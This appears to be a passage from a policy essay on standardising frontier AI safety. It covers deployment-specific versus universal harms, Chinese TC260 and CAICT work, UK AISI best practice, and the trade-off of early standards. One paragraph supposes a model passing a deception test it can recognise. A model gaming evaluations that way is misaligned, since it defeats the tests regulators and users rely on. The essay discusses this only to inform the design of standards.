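This works for harm that depends on the customer's setting, but not for dangers that exist wherever the model is used, such as help with a biological weapon, because a customer who wants that help will not check any assumptions. For these dangers, only the developer can set a limit and test against it before release. The benchmark from CAICT, the Chinese state research institute, is divided similarly. AI Safety in China describes one set of tests for frontier risks and another for "scenario safety" in fields such as energy, finance and transport.

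Some harms would still be no single party's responsibility. If a model makes each of a million fraudulent emails slightly more convincing, no single use looks unacceptable, and the harm comes from all of them together. A standard for one product or one deployment is poorly suited to limiting this kind of harm.

### Whether to standardise frontier safety now

Some experts want to start writing standards for the most capable models despite all this. Zhou Bowen, who chairs the AI safety group at China's TC260 committee, called at its first meeting in March 2026 for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". AI Safety in China reports that Zhou also wanted countries to explore recognising one another's evaluation results. Scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law have called for a legal framework that includes technical safety standards for frontier AI and accountability for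 extreme risks.

There is a good practical argument for writing standards before researchers can measure deception reliably. Developers already use these models internally and sell them to the public, and without a standard, each company follows its own practice. Committees are also slow, so one that waits for reliable measurements will publish its standard some years after they become available, and models used in the meantime will have had no common test. Even a failed draft can be useful if experts discover where they disagree while writing it.

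The case for waiting is that a weak practice is hard to remove once it is written into a standard. In a 2025 newsletter post on the delays to Europe's AI standards, standards expert Adam Leon Smith notes that the regulator had requested standards in areas with no existing state of the art. He also mentions that the revision of a European cement standard had taken more than a decade. Companies that have paid to meet a standard, and certifiers that earn money from it, have reasons to resist a stricter version. The problem is worse when the standard has legal effect. If a developer had a presumption of conformity because its model passed a deception test that the model could recognise, the authorities would have to prove that the model was unsafe without a better test.

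The two sides disagree mainly about whether a weak first standard leads to a good one sooner. The American dresser standard can support either answer. Regulators could discredit its tests because dressers that met the standard had still killed children, but it took 23 years and an act of Congress to get more realistic tests. Listing a risk in an official framework early also does not ensure that anyone will test for it. In 2025, CAICT published benchmark results only for hallucinations and the security of coding models, a narrower range than it had promised in its 2024 framework.

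In September 2026, the British prime minister promised work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely and with appropriate transparency. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) explains that the institute will first work with developers on best practice, which could later inform formal standards. It is not seeking to impose requirements. Starting with voluntary best practice should keep untested ideas out of formal standards, but the developers with the worst practices are free to ignore it.

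Whether committees should set standards now or wait probably depends on the subject. Engineers know a good deal about restricting an agent's access, protecting model weights and reporting incidents, so committees have little reason to wait on those. For deception and dangerous abilities, committees could publish test methods now without a pass mark or any legal presumption, so that developers' results become comparable before anyone has to defend a threshold. Committees could also let these methods expire, perhaps after a year, unless they vote to renew them. Supporters of a weak test would then have to justify it again at each renewal, although a deadlocked committee could leave developers with no test.
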